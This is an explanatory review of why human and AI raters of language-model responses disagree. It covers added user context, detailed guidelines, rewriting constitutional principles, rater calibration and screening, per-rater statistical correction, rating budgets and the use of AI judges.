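| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 71.3% | 39% | 54% |
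| | Raters | 74.0% | 37% | 50% |
| | Raters and models | 74.3% | 49% | 34% |

Malaviya and colleagues report that agreement rose by about 3 to 5 points for people and 3 to 10 points for AI judges. But the largest rise for people was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama when the models also had the context. This was the only statistically significant rise for people, while all six rises for AI judges were significant.

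A difference of a few percentage points matters more on this scale than it seems to, because an example counts as 67% if two of three raters agree and 33% even if all three differ. Three people answering at random, with an occasional tie, would score about two thirds, so raters without context did only a little better than chance. The published figures imply that all three raters agreed on about 26% of examples without context, 31% when only the raters had it, and 36% when the models had it too.

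Most of the disagreement therefore remained even when raters knew about nine things about the user. Some of it probably reflects taste, and some may reflect different ideas of what makes a response better. But when given context, both people and AI judges cited surface qualities such as style and length as reasons less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Some of the improvement may have come from the procedure. Raters who were given the context marked whether each response met each of the user's needs before giving an overall preference. Any checklist like this could make people read more carefully and consider the same points. Among examples where one response met more of the needs than the other, agreement was between 77% and 83%.

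In the human ratings, GPT-4o overtook Gemini and Gemma overtook Jamba, but only after the models had seen the context and written new responses. When only the raters saw the context, none of the three human rankings changed. The reversals therefore seem to reflect which model adapts better to a user's needs, rather than raters' misjudgment of the original responses. AI judges did reverse all three rankings when only they saw the context, though Claude and Llama had been nearly tied beforehand.

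### Invented context changes the question

Adding that the user has high blood pressure makes the question "Is coffee good for me?" clearer, but it also changes the question, because the person who asked may not have that condition. Raters may agree that the more cautious response is better for this invented user, but their agreement doesn't show which response suits most people who ask.

With nine follow-up questions and three possible answers to each, a single prompt has 19,683 versions, so one context covers a very small fraction of them. A developer could sample several versions in proportion to real users' needs, if those are known, or ask the users themselves.

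The developer also has to include the added context in the reward model's training data. If raters judged answers to the version about high blood pressure but the reward model is trained only on "Is coffee good for you?", it may learn to prefer warnings about blood pressure for everyone. The context would then be hidden from the reward model, just as raters' different readings are.

### Defining the criterion

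In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much guidance people need to apply a word the same way. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
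| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no visible benefit. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal view, and Röttger and colleagues infer that those given the definition relied on their own opinions. For preference data, this suggests that adding "helpful means useful to the user" to a question would achieve little, because raters would still have to decide what is useful.

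A newer experiment tested a revision of existing rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated tasks from 14 political science studies in which coders sorted texts into categories rather than labeling preferences. In one task, coders read advice that US officials gave during Cold War crises and decided whether it was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters.

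The three researchers coded 100 of these texts themselves, and their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.27. One of them then wrote a more detailed codebook (the rules for the task), and when all three coded the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, reaching 0.54 to 0.64 for several models. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

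The three researchers' gain may be partly due to practice, since they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Nakamura and colleagues randomly gave crowdworkers either the old or the new codebook for 20 of the texts.

| | Old codebook (10 people) | New codebook (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha among the crowdworkers | 0.05 | 0.36 |
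| Average disagreement per text (0 to 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with the three researchers | 60% | 66% |

Disagreement here is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answered yes. A disagreement of 0.42 corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30, and 0.29 to about 83 to 17. The fall in disagreement is statistically significant (p-value 0.005), but the rise in agreement with the researchers is not (p-value 0.17). The new codebook clearly made crowdworkers more consistent with one another, but it is less certain that it brought them closer to the intended reading.

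It is also unclear which change helped. The researchers describe the new codebook as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the definition and rules in the two versions in their appendix are worded almost identically, and the visible difference is four example texts, two political and two military. Unless the appendix shows the wrong version of the original codebook, the examples may account for most of the improvement.

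### One reading, or each rater's own

Before writing detailed guidelines, a developer must decide whether all raters should apply the same interpretation. Röttger and colleagues call instructions prescriptive if raters are meant to apply one stated view, and descriptive if raters are meant to give their own.

Prescriptive instructions suit a developer who wants a model to behave in a particular way. Disagreement then means that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to the view the developer chose. But such guidelines are hard to write. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Raters need time to learn and consult the guidelines, and whoever writes them may overlook the views of minorities.

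Descriptive instructions suit a developer who wants to know what different people prefer, but these instructions require far more raters, since three or five people can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. Disagreement under descriptive instructions is also harder to interpret. A kappa of 0.20 among people who gave their personal view could reflect different beliefs about hatred, different readings of "hateful" or plain mistakes.

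Many projects don't consistently ask raters either to give their own views or to apply one standard. Röttger and colleagues warn that the resulting data neither capture a range of views nor reflect a single one. For example, Anthropic asked raters for its early dataset to use their own intuitions about helpfulness, which is a descriptive instruction, but developers have often trained a single reward model on the labels, as if the raters had applied one standard.

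### Rewriting rules until interpreters agree

Some developers have AI models judge responses by a list of written principles, an approach Anthropic introduced as constitutional AI. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue that many such principles conflict with one another or are too vague to follow. In their example, choosing the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run" can clash with a principle about respecting people's independence. Even "minimize harm" may cover only physical harm, or also harm to someone's feelings or reputation.

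The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution into rules and had five open models judge whether real chatbot responses followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half the responses.

Researchers borrowed two remedies from law. One is to leave the rule unchanged but tell every interpreter how to read it, for example narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose. They tried 12 such strategies on the five rules the models had disagreed about most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy, but no strategy worked for every rule. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only one of the 12 removed more disagreement than it created.

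The other remedy rewrites the rule. The researchers had one model judge each response 12 times, once with each strategy, and measured how far the verdicts differed:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the 12 verdicts that are y, where y is either "complies" or "doesn't comply". D is 0 when all 12 agree, 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split six to six. A second model proposed new wordings of the rules, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered the average D. The table shortens the rules and gives the average D for 5,000 responses that the researchers had not used to revise the rules.

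| Original rule | Revised rule | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
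| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. One, for example, replaces a requirement to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it. Interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether a pancake recipe, which doesn't oppose torture, violates the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. The new rule is also weaker, because a neutral description of torture might satisfy it and still fail the original.

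A low D doesn't show whether a rule is still useful. If nearly every response complies, all 12 verdicts will match, but the rule will no longer help anyone choose between responses. The method can also change what a rule is about. One discarded revision of the rule about long-term risks required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", and interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains one.

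He and colleagues asked seven people to check for such changes in meaning. Most of them saw no substantial shift in the revisions in the table, but they judged only the wording of the rules. The interpreters were all models, and the rewriting test used a single model with 12 different prompts as its interpreters. It is therefore untested whether the new rules would help human raters agree.

### Deciding conflicts by rule or by example

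These tests all used one rule at a time, so none measured what happens when two rules conflict. Buyl and colleagues found that such conflicts are common. The simplest remedy is to rank the rules by priority.

An order of priority may resolve fewer disagreements than it seems to. In Buyl and colleagues' example of the tired user, one response sends the user to a doctor over a possible brain tumor, and the other is reassuring. Even if the developer ranked accuracy above avoiding alarm, raters could still disagree about which response is more accurate, because the first exaggerates the danger and the second has no basis for its reassurance.

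Courts also rely on decided cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares aligning AI models to judging. A judge starts from a general rule and then looks at how earlier courts applied it, and each decision makes the rule's meaning more specific. A developer could give raters something similar by recording the facts of a difficult pair, the choice and the reason for it:

*A user reports tiredness. Prefer the response that recommends a doctor, even though it is alarming, because false reassurance could delay treatment. Decide otherwise if it claims that a tumor is likely.*

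Raters need the last sentence to know which cases the decision covers. Without it, some might conclude that they should always prefer the more cautious response.

Decided cases still leave room for disagreement. Caputo notes that earlier decisions sometimes support several rules equally well, and a judge must then rely on principle or policy. A rater judging a new pair about chest pain might compare it with the case about tiredness or with another about needless panic. Caputo's argument is purely theoretical. The closest evidence that cases help comes from the revised political science codebook, but its four examples illustrated a category and did not settle a conflict.

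Developers can at least find out where their guidelines fail. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, since projects usually lose that information. If two raters disagree and cite different guidelines, those guidelines probably need an order of priority. If they cite the same guideline, its wording is more likely the problem. The records also let developers find the labels to recheck when they change a guideline.

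### What guidelines leave unsettled

Carefully revising guidelines doesn't always produce high agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes seven labeling tasks for which professional raters followed detailed guidelines. All ten raters first labeled about 50 items from each task. The researchers collected the raters' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five raters then labeled each of 1,500 items per task.

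Fleiss' kappa still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. It was above 0.80 for sorting bills, identifying medical terms and classifying product images, but only 0.56 for judging whether an image and a text were related, 0.45 for classifying social texts and 0.39 for assessing the privacy of information about diseases. Guidelines may work better when raters identify what something is than when they judge how much of a quality it has. Choosing the more helpful response seems closer to the second kind of task.

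Ke and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they say that their revision ensured that the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty rather than inconsistent readings of the rules. They describe only one round of questions, based on a small sample, and later items could have exposed further gaps. They also report no kappa from before the revision, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

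Expertise doesn't remove the difficulty either. Nakamura and colleagues had five specialists code texts from two of the political science studies. The specialists agreed 93% of the time on texts that AI models had coded alike, but only 60% of the time on texts the models had coded differently.

Forcing raters to resolve their remaining doubts can make the data look better than they are. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as a "no" may raise agreement but lower validity. They suggest marking such items as ambiguous and reporting a range. Suppose model X is clearly better on 90 of 200 pairs, model Y on 70, and the other 40 depend on how one reads the question. X's share of wins then lies between 45% (90/200) and 65% (130/200). Because this range includes 50%, the developer can't say which model is better without first choosing a reading.

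### A vague instruction, rewritten

The blood pressure example began with the question "Which response is more helpful?" A developer who wants responses that are easy to act on could replace it with this:

**Which response would better help this user decide what to do next?**

| Instruction to the rater | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| Judge for the user, not for yourself. If the prompt doesn't describe the user, assume an adult with no special training. | Whose needs count |
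| Count background information only if the user needs it to decide. | Whether "helpful" means informative |
| Count length, layout and tone only if they make the next step easier to find or follow. | How much style matters |
| A factual error that could change the user's decision outweighs everything else. | What to do when accuracy and ease of use conflict |
| If neither response would help more, mark "no difference". | How to answer without a preference |
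| If the request has two plausible meanings that favor different responses, mark "unclear" and write down both. | Which reading of the prompt to use |
| Example: for a reading of 138 over 88, prefer a short plan for measuring at home to six paragraphs on causes and drugs. Decide otherwise if the plan contains a dangerous error. | How the rules apply to a real pair |

Ruth took "helpful" to mean informative and Omar took it to mean reassuring, but both should now join Jean in choosing the short response. If the long response contained the week's plan instead, all three should choose that one. Lena, who values peace of mind most, may still think the assistant should be more reassuring, but she can answer the question without pretending to agree.

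This is a prescriptive instruction, so the labels would no longer show how many people want information or comfort. It also doesn't fit every prompt. A user who asks how volcanoes form has no decision to make, so the developer would need another question for prompts like that. Raters may also forget a rule or apply it badly, which depends partly on their training.

None of the experiments above tested a rewritten criterion on human preference labels, but a developer could do so cheaply. It could randomly give half the raters the old question and half the new one, using response pairs on which the possible readings favor different responses. The developer should judge those pairs beforehand. If raters given the new question agree more with one another than raters given the old one, but no more with the developer, the new wording has probably given them a shared reading that the developer didn't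 intend.

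## Do training and calibrating raters help?

Raters can apply even a carefully worded question in different ways. Developers can use rater calibration, which trains raters on shared examples until they apply a criterion the same way, or statistical adjustment, which corrects recorded scores for estimated differences between raters. Adjustment takes few resources and works on existing data, but only calibration can change how raters interpret the question.

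### A calibration round

A full calibration round has five steps:

1. Each rater judges the same responses alone.
2. The developer compares the answers and picks out the largest disagreements.
3. The raters explain their reasons, and the developer tells them which reading it intended.
4. The developer adds the decision to the guideline.
5. The raters judge new responses alone, and the developer checks whether agreement has risen.

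If Ruth, Omar and Jean explained their choices about blood pressure, the developer would learn that Omar and Jean had picked the same response for different reasons. A developer who discusses only the pairs on which raters disagreed could miss such differences, so it helps to ask for reasons on a few unanimous pairs too.

Published calibration rounds are often small. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters score 10 responses from 0 to 3 and discuss any scores at least two points apart. This rule would miss a rater who was always one point stricter than the other, which is a large difference on such a short scale, but the researchers look for such biases separately.

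In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five recorded sessions with a voice assistant, then met with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret unclear parts of the rubric. The researchers kept informal notes and left the rubric's scoring examples unchanged. This can work for three people on a short project, but a rater who joined later would get the rubric without the agreed interpretation.

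*Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessment in health professions education, describes a more structured method called frame-of-reference training. Raters compare examples of different levels of performance, practice rating, get feedback and discuss their reasoning. For preference data, the examples could be pairs of responses, each with the developer's choice and the reason for it.

### Testing the gain on new items

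Agreement on items that raters have already discussed is a poor measure of calibration. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The discussion had settled those comparisons, but the researchers could still have disagreed about new ones.

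Even when raters answer independently, their agreement can be misleading if they have labeled the same items before. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters labeled 120 records of AI agents at work. They agreed 65.0% of the time on one of the three questions, so they met, revised the guideline and labeled the same records again. Agreement rose to 74.2%, or 11 more records, but some of that gain may have come from seeing every record a second time. Kappa was still only 0.306 after the meeting, partly because each rater answered "yes" at least 69% of the time.

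The researchers had decided in advance to hold only one meeting. This was a sensible precaution, because a team that repeats the process until agreement reaches a target may eventually reach it by chance.

In *EduIllustrate* (2026), 20 raters discussed borderline cases and then scored five new AI-generated explanations that were not in the final test set. Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.60, which the researchers considered good enough to proceed. But they report no agreement figure from before the discussion, so the result doesn't show how much the discussion helped.

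Most calibration rounds have too few items to measure the gain in agreement. With two raters, a developer would need about 330 items before the discussion and 330 different ones afterwards to reliably detect a rise from 65% to 75%. The developer would also need to split the items between the two rounds at random, because an easier second set would look like an improvement.

Discussion can lead all the raters to the same wrong reading of a question, so agreement alone doesn't show that training worked. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters coded model responses before and after a workshop, and the researchers compared each rater's codes with labels from three experts. A developer could likewise compare raters' answers with its own judgments.

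*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a study of television violence in which the researchers focused on getting high agreement and succeeded. But *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

### OpenAI's two summarization projects

In OpenAI's early summarization work, raters and researchers meant different things by quality. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. They had written instructions and about 100 example comparisons from the researchers.

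The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Careful raters who put accuracy first could reasonably have favored copied sentences, which are usually true to the source, while hurried raters might have favored them because copying is quick to check. The labels don't show which explanation was more common.

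Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with raters. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters and wrote instructions. New raters then did paid practice, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the main work, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and the researchers held occasional video calls about disagreements.

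Raters also wrote down how they interpreted each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story.

| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's task | Pick the best of four | Pick the better of two |
| Agreement expected from guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Researchers with one another | About 60% | 73% |
| Researchers with raters | 46% | 77% |

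The 2019 rater figure is for Reddit summaries, and the 2020 figures are for summaries from one model. Across the whole 2020 training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time.

The raw percentages aren't comparable because choosing among four options is harder. After correcting for guessing, as kappa does, the researchers' agreement with one another was almost the same in both projects, at 0.47 and 0.46, while their agreement with raters rose from 0.28 to 0.54. This suggests that raters came much closer to the researchers' idea of a good summary.

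The agreement that Stiennon and colleagues report can't be credited to training alone, because they also selected their raters. They kept only those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the weakest. Selection can raise agreement even if raters learn nothing, because a developer can hire only people who already interpret the question as it does.

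The 2020 team also recruited raters from more sources, filtered the Reddit posts, used different models and collected labels in large batches. In 2019, raters judged summaries while the model was still training, which made poor work harder to catch in time. The 2020 agreement figures also exclude comparisons where either person had no preference.

The raters' judgments of copied text also suggest that their standards differed. In 2019, raters preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts, though the filtering had probably improved the human-written summaries too. For news articles, the 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. Some of what looked like a misreading in 2019 may therefore have been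 a fair judgment of poor human-written summaries.

### Evidence from essay scoring

No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned preference raters to training or no training. There is more direct evidence from essay scoring, where small experiments with control groups have found that training can reduce errors such as excessive severity or leniency. Among new essay raters, an extra training session raised accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent, but had a smaller effect on the essays used to monitor their scoring.

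Experienced raters may have less to gain. *Re-training writing raters online* compared online and face-to-face retraining and found that both groups were consistent before and after. The online group may have become slightly more consistent, while the face-to-face group's ratings varied slightly more.

Long training doesn't guarantee high agreement either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, linguistics trainees had a semester of intensive training with homework and group discussion, but their agreement was still too low for the researchers to consider the labels reliable enough to train a classifier. The researchers suggest that the study's design was partly responsible, including the decision to label whole documents. More practice can't fix disagreement caused by asking for one label where several would be reasonable.

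### What screening catches and misses

Developers also screen raters before and during a project, and resolve the disagreements that remain.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test with easy pairs | People who guess or misunderstand the basic task | Different readings on harder pairs |
| Hidden check items | Lapses of attention during the work | Misreadings that don't affect the check items |
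| Adjudication, which settles a disputed label | Slips and details that one rater overlooked | Mistakes that all the raters share |
| Removing raters who often disagree with others | Some careless raters | Careless raters whose answers look normal |

Lyu and colleagues gave 50 applicants a qualification test of 10 pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart. Applicants needed at least nine correct answers, and 16 joined the project. Someone guessing at random would pass only about 1% of the time, so the test was good at screening out guessers. But it didn't measure how applicants would judge close pairs, and agreement on the real task was only 67%.

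*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar result for German comments on TikTok. Six of eight recruits passed the qualification stage, but alpha in the main task was only 0.43. Pairs of raters agreed on more than 90% of items about clear-cut topics and on 56% to 69% of items about contested ones. Neither study shows what agreement would have been without the qualification test.

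Projects use hidden check items to keep screening raters after they qualify. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 9.4% of training-phase tasks were attention tests. Auditors also graded the raters' written reasons for their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Written reasons can reveal a misunderstanding even when the rater's answer is correct.

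*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets two conditions for items used to check raters' work. The answers to these items must be sufficiently certain, and the items must look like the others so that raters can't save their effort for the checks.

A check item with a disputed answer can cause a project to remove the wrong rater. Suppose a project uses 10 check pairs and raters must get eight right to pass. Seven pairs have an obvious answer, but the other three depend on whether "helpful" means informative or easy to act on. The answer key is based on "informative", but the developer has never told raters which meaning to use. Jean takes it to mean easy to act on, so she gets all seven clear pairs right, fails the other three and is removed. A careless rater who takes it to mean informative can miss two of the clear pairs and still pass.

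The three disputed pairs would be useful if the developer had explained its reading beforehand. A rater who failed them would then need more explanation, and a rater who failed the obvious pairs would need to pay more attention. The developer should therefore score the two groups of pairs separately.

Adjudication can be a majority vote, a discussion or a decision by another person. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which examined how researchers evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only about 30% of papers explained how they resolved disagreements. Of those, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers and 17% sought a consensus.

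Discussing a disagreement works well when one rater has noticed a factual error that the other missed. If the raters disagree about what "helpful" means, the outcome may only reflect who argued more persuasively. A majority vote produces a label but doesn't show why the raters disagreed. With either method, developers should keep the original answers, because the final label alone doesn't show that there was a disagreement.

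Removing raters who disagree with the majority is riskier. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) collected 1,149,144 ratings of AI-generated images of people wearing clothes. It excluded raters who failed simple checks, gave the same answer to more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This removed 58% of the ratings, leaving 480,412. It then dropped every questionnaire with an alpha of 0.4 or below, which accounts for part of the rise in average alpha from 0.286 to 0.550.

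*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that such filters often target the wrong people in subjective tasks. Most careless raters' answers had much the same distribution as good raters' answers, and the careless raters who did stand out tended to repeat a fixed pattern. Filtering out raters with unusual answers could therefore remove careful people with minority opinions. The filters worked best when they removed only a few raters. In OpenAI's 2020 project, leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model.

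### Correcting scores for each rater

Statistical adjustment keeps these raters and changes how the developer interprets their scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a straight line for each rater that converts a reward model's score r into the score that the rater would probably give:

rater's score = slope × r + offset + error

The offset captures how high or low the person scores in general. The slope captures how far their scores move when the reward model's score changes by one point. With only a few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, so PEBS pulls them towards the average for all raters. For the offset,

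offset used = ω × rater's own offset + (1 − ω) × average offset

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true offsets between raters, and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. More ratings make V smaller and ω larger, so the rater's own data count for more. The method treats the slope the same way.

Suppose the average rater's line is 50 + 10r. Mina has the same slope, but the offset estimated from her own ratings is 30. The variance of offsets between raters is 100, and V is 600 divided by the number of ratings. The table shows the prediction for a response with r = 2.

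| Mina's ratings so far | ω | Offset used | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 54 | 0.9 | 32 | 52 |

A developer can also use the line in reverse. After 54 ratings, a 52 from Mina corresponds to a 70 from the average rater.

On PRISM, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error from 25.52 to 23.33 points on the 100-point scale (8.58%), compared with using one line for everybody. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, it reduced the error by 9.66%. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the PRISM reduction held up fairly well, at 7.55%.

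Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offset, and correcting only that reduced Raj's error by 7.46%. A developer doesn't need a good reward model to get that part of the gain, because knowing that Mina usually gives low scores is enough to predict another low score.

PEBS needs about five ratings per rater before it beats the common line, and with about three it does worse. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. This risk is particularly high for raters with unusual scoring habits and few ratings, because the method pulls them strongly towards the average. On MultiPref, where raters chose between responses, the error fell by only 0.47%.

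The correction doesn't improve predictions of which response a rater will choose. On PRISM, accuracy was 68.34% with or without it, because a linear correction with a positive slope can stretch or shift the scores but can't change their order.

For the same reason, PEBS corrects for how a rater uses the scale but not for a different interpretation of the criterion. Suppose the reward model gives the short response about blood pressure a 2 and the long one a 1, while Ruth gives them 60 and 80. No line with a positive slope can reproduce her order. If she often disagrees with the reward model, PEBS may fit a nearly flat line to her scores, as it would for someone who ranks responses as the model does but only uses scores between 60 and 65. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, but the slope alone can't show whether a rater has different values, interprets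 the question differently or habitually uses a narrow range.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it among judging more pairs, having more raters judge each pair, and asking raters to judge some pairs again. The best division depends on what the labels are for.

For training data, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Where enough raters had judged the same pairs, the most common label from three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. With 3,000 judgments, a developer could have 3,000 labels that agree 72% of the time or 1,000 that agree 77% of the time. The larger set is attractive if the mistakes are random, but neither option corrects a misreading that the raters share.

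Evaluation often needs more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide ratings among items so that repeating a comparison of models would give the same result. For every dataset they tested, at least one measure of performance needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item. Measures that use the whole distribution of answers benefited most from additional raters. A majority label discards that distribution, so two items can have the same label even if raters were much more divided over one of them, as Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates.

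The best number of raters per item can rise further when researchers account for each rater's habits. A strict rater affects every item they judge, so their ratings aren't independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset when the analysis included these habits. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, it rose from 40 to 100 for one measure.

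Adding raters won't produce a consensus if they follow different conventions. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated groups of people labeling objects in images. Agreement scores improved little beyond six to eight raters, and they fell when the raters split into two sizable camps with different conventions, even if there were more raters overall. When raters are split like this, the developer would do better to spend money on finding out what the camps disagree about.

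Repeated items add little information about which response is better, but they show how much raters waver. A developer with 25 raters and 10,000 judgments, or 400 per rater, might divide them like this:

| Use | Judgments per rater | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, one rater each | 280 | 7,000 |
| 300 shared pairs, five raters each | 60 | 1,500 |
| Calibration: 10 pairs before discussion and 10 new ones after | 20 | 500 |
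| Hidden check items | 20 | 500 |
| Repeats of the rater's own earlier pairs | 20 | 500 |

In this plan for training a reward model, 30% of the budget goes to learning about the raters. The shared pairs make up 15% of each rater's work, within the 10% to 20% that Stiennon and colleagues used. If the shared pairs and repeats showed little disagreement early on, the developer could move more of the remaining judgments to new pairs. To compare two finished models, the developer would move most of the 7,000 single judgments to the shared pairs and have more than 10 people judge each pair.

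## Do AI raters avoid the problem?

Training and calibration bring a group of people closer to one reading of the question. A developer could instead use an AI rater, a model that judges responses in place of a person. One model can apply the same prompt to every item, with no fatigue or turnover, and the developer can rerun it on the whole dataset if the instructions change. AI raters are also cheap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, used 110,571 model calls that cost about $460 in total, or less than half a cent each.

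### Agreement between models

AI raters often agree with one another more than people do, but the models that interpreted vague constitutional principles were an exception. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), six models and three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77% to 80% |
| Two models | 90% to 96% |
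| A student and a model | 74% to 90% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences, but they gave the students and the models different instructions. The students chose the response they preferred or called a tie. The models scored both responses for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then again in reverse order, and the researchers averaged the scores. Some of the models' extra agreement may come from this shared definition of quality.

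The students also differed in how often they agreed with the models. One agreed with them on 83% to 90% of pairs, and another on 74% to 80%. If the models all interpret the question the same way, their interpretation is closer to the first student's than to the second's.

### AI labels with and without human guidance

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares AI and human labels for training reward models. The researchers began with a reward model trained on a small, checked dataset. They then added preference pairs from public sources, using either AI raters or people to decide which pairs to keep. Using AI raters alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while using people raised it by 2.3. When the AI raters' prompt included similar pairs that people had already labeled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with plain AI labels.

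Human raters also needed guidance, which together with tools accounted for most of their advantage. In a second experiment, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on each pair, including what the user wanted and how to judge the responses. It reached 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI assistants. The AI raters date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better on their own.

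### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether AI raters use a set of questions the way people do. They used a hate-speech dataset of 50,070 comments, which more than 11,000 people had rated by answering ten questions per comment. The questions ranged from whether a comment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The dataset's makers had used these ratings to build a Rasch scale of hatefulness. Sachdeva and Boudol put nine models on this scale, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

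All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median person. They also differed from one another. For the same comment and question, Llama 3.3's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones generally gave hateful ratings less readily, which put them closer to the median person.

This difference in severity varied from question to question, so a developer could not remove it with one constant correction. Every model was even more likely to label a comment hate speech than its overall severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanizing a group, calling for violence or calling for genocide.

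Two comments with especially large gaps between people's and models' answers suggest why. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. The other described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for genocide, while only one model did.

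Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally, but apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group. They suspect that safety training causes this broad use of "hate speech". The literal reading of the severe questions may be correct. The genocide question, for example, is about "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can call for violence without calling for mass killing.

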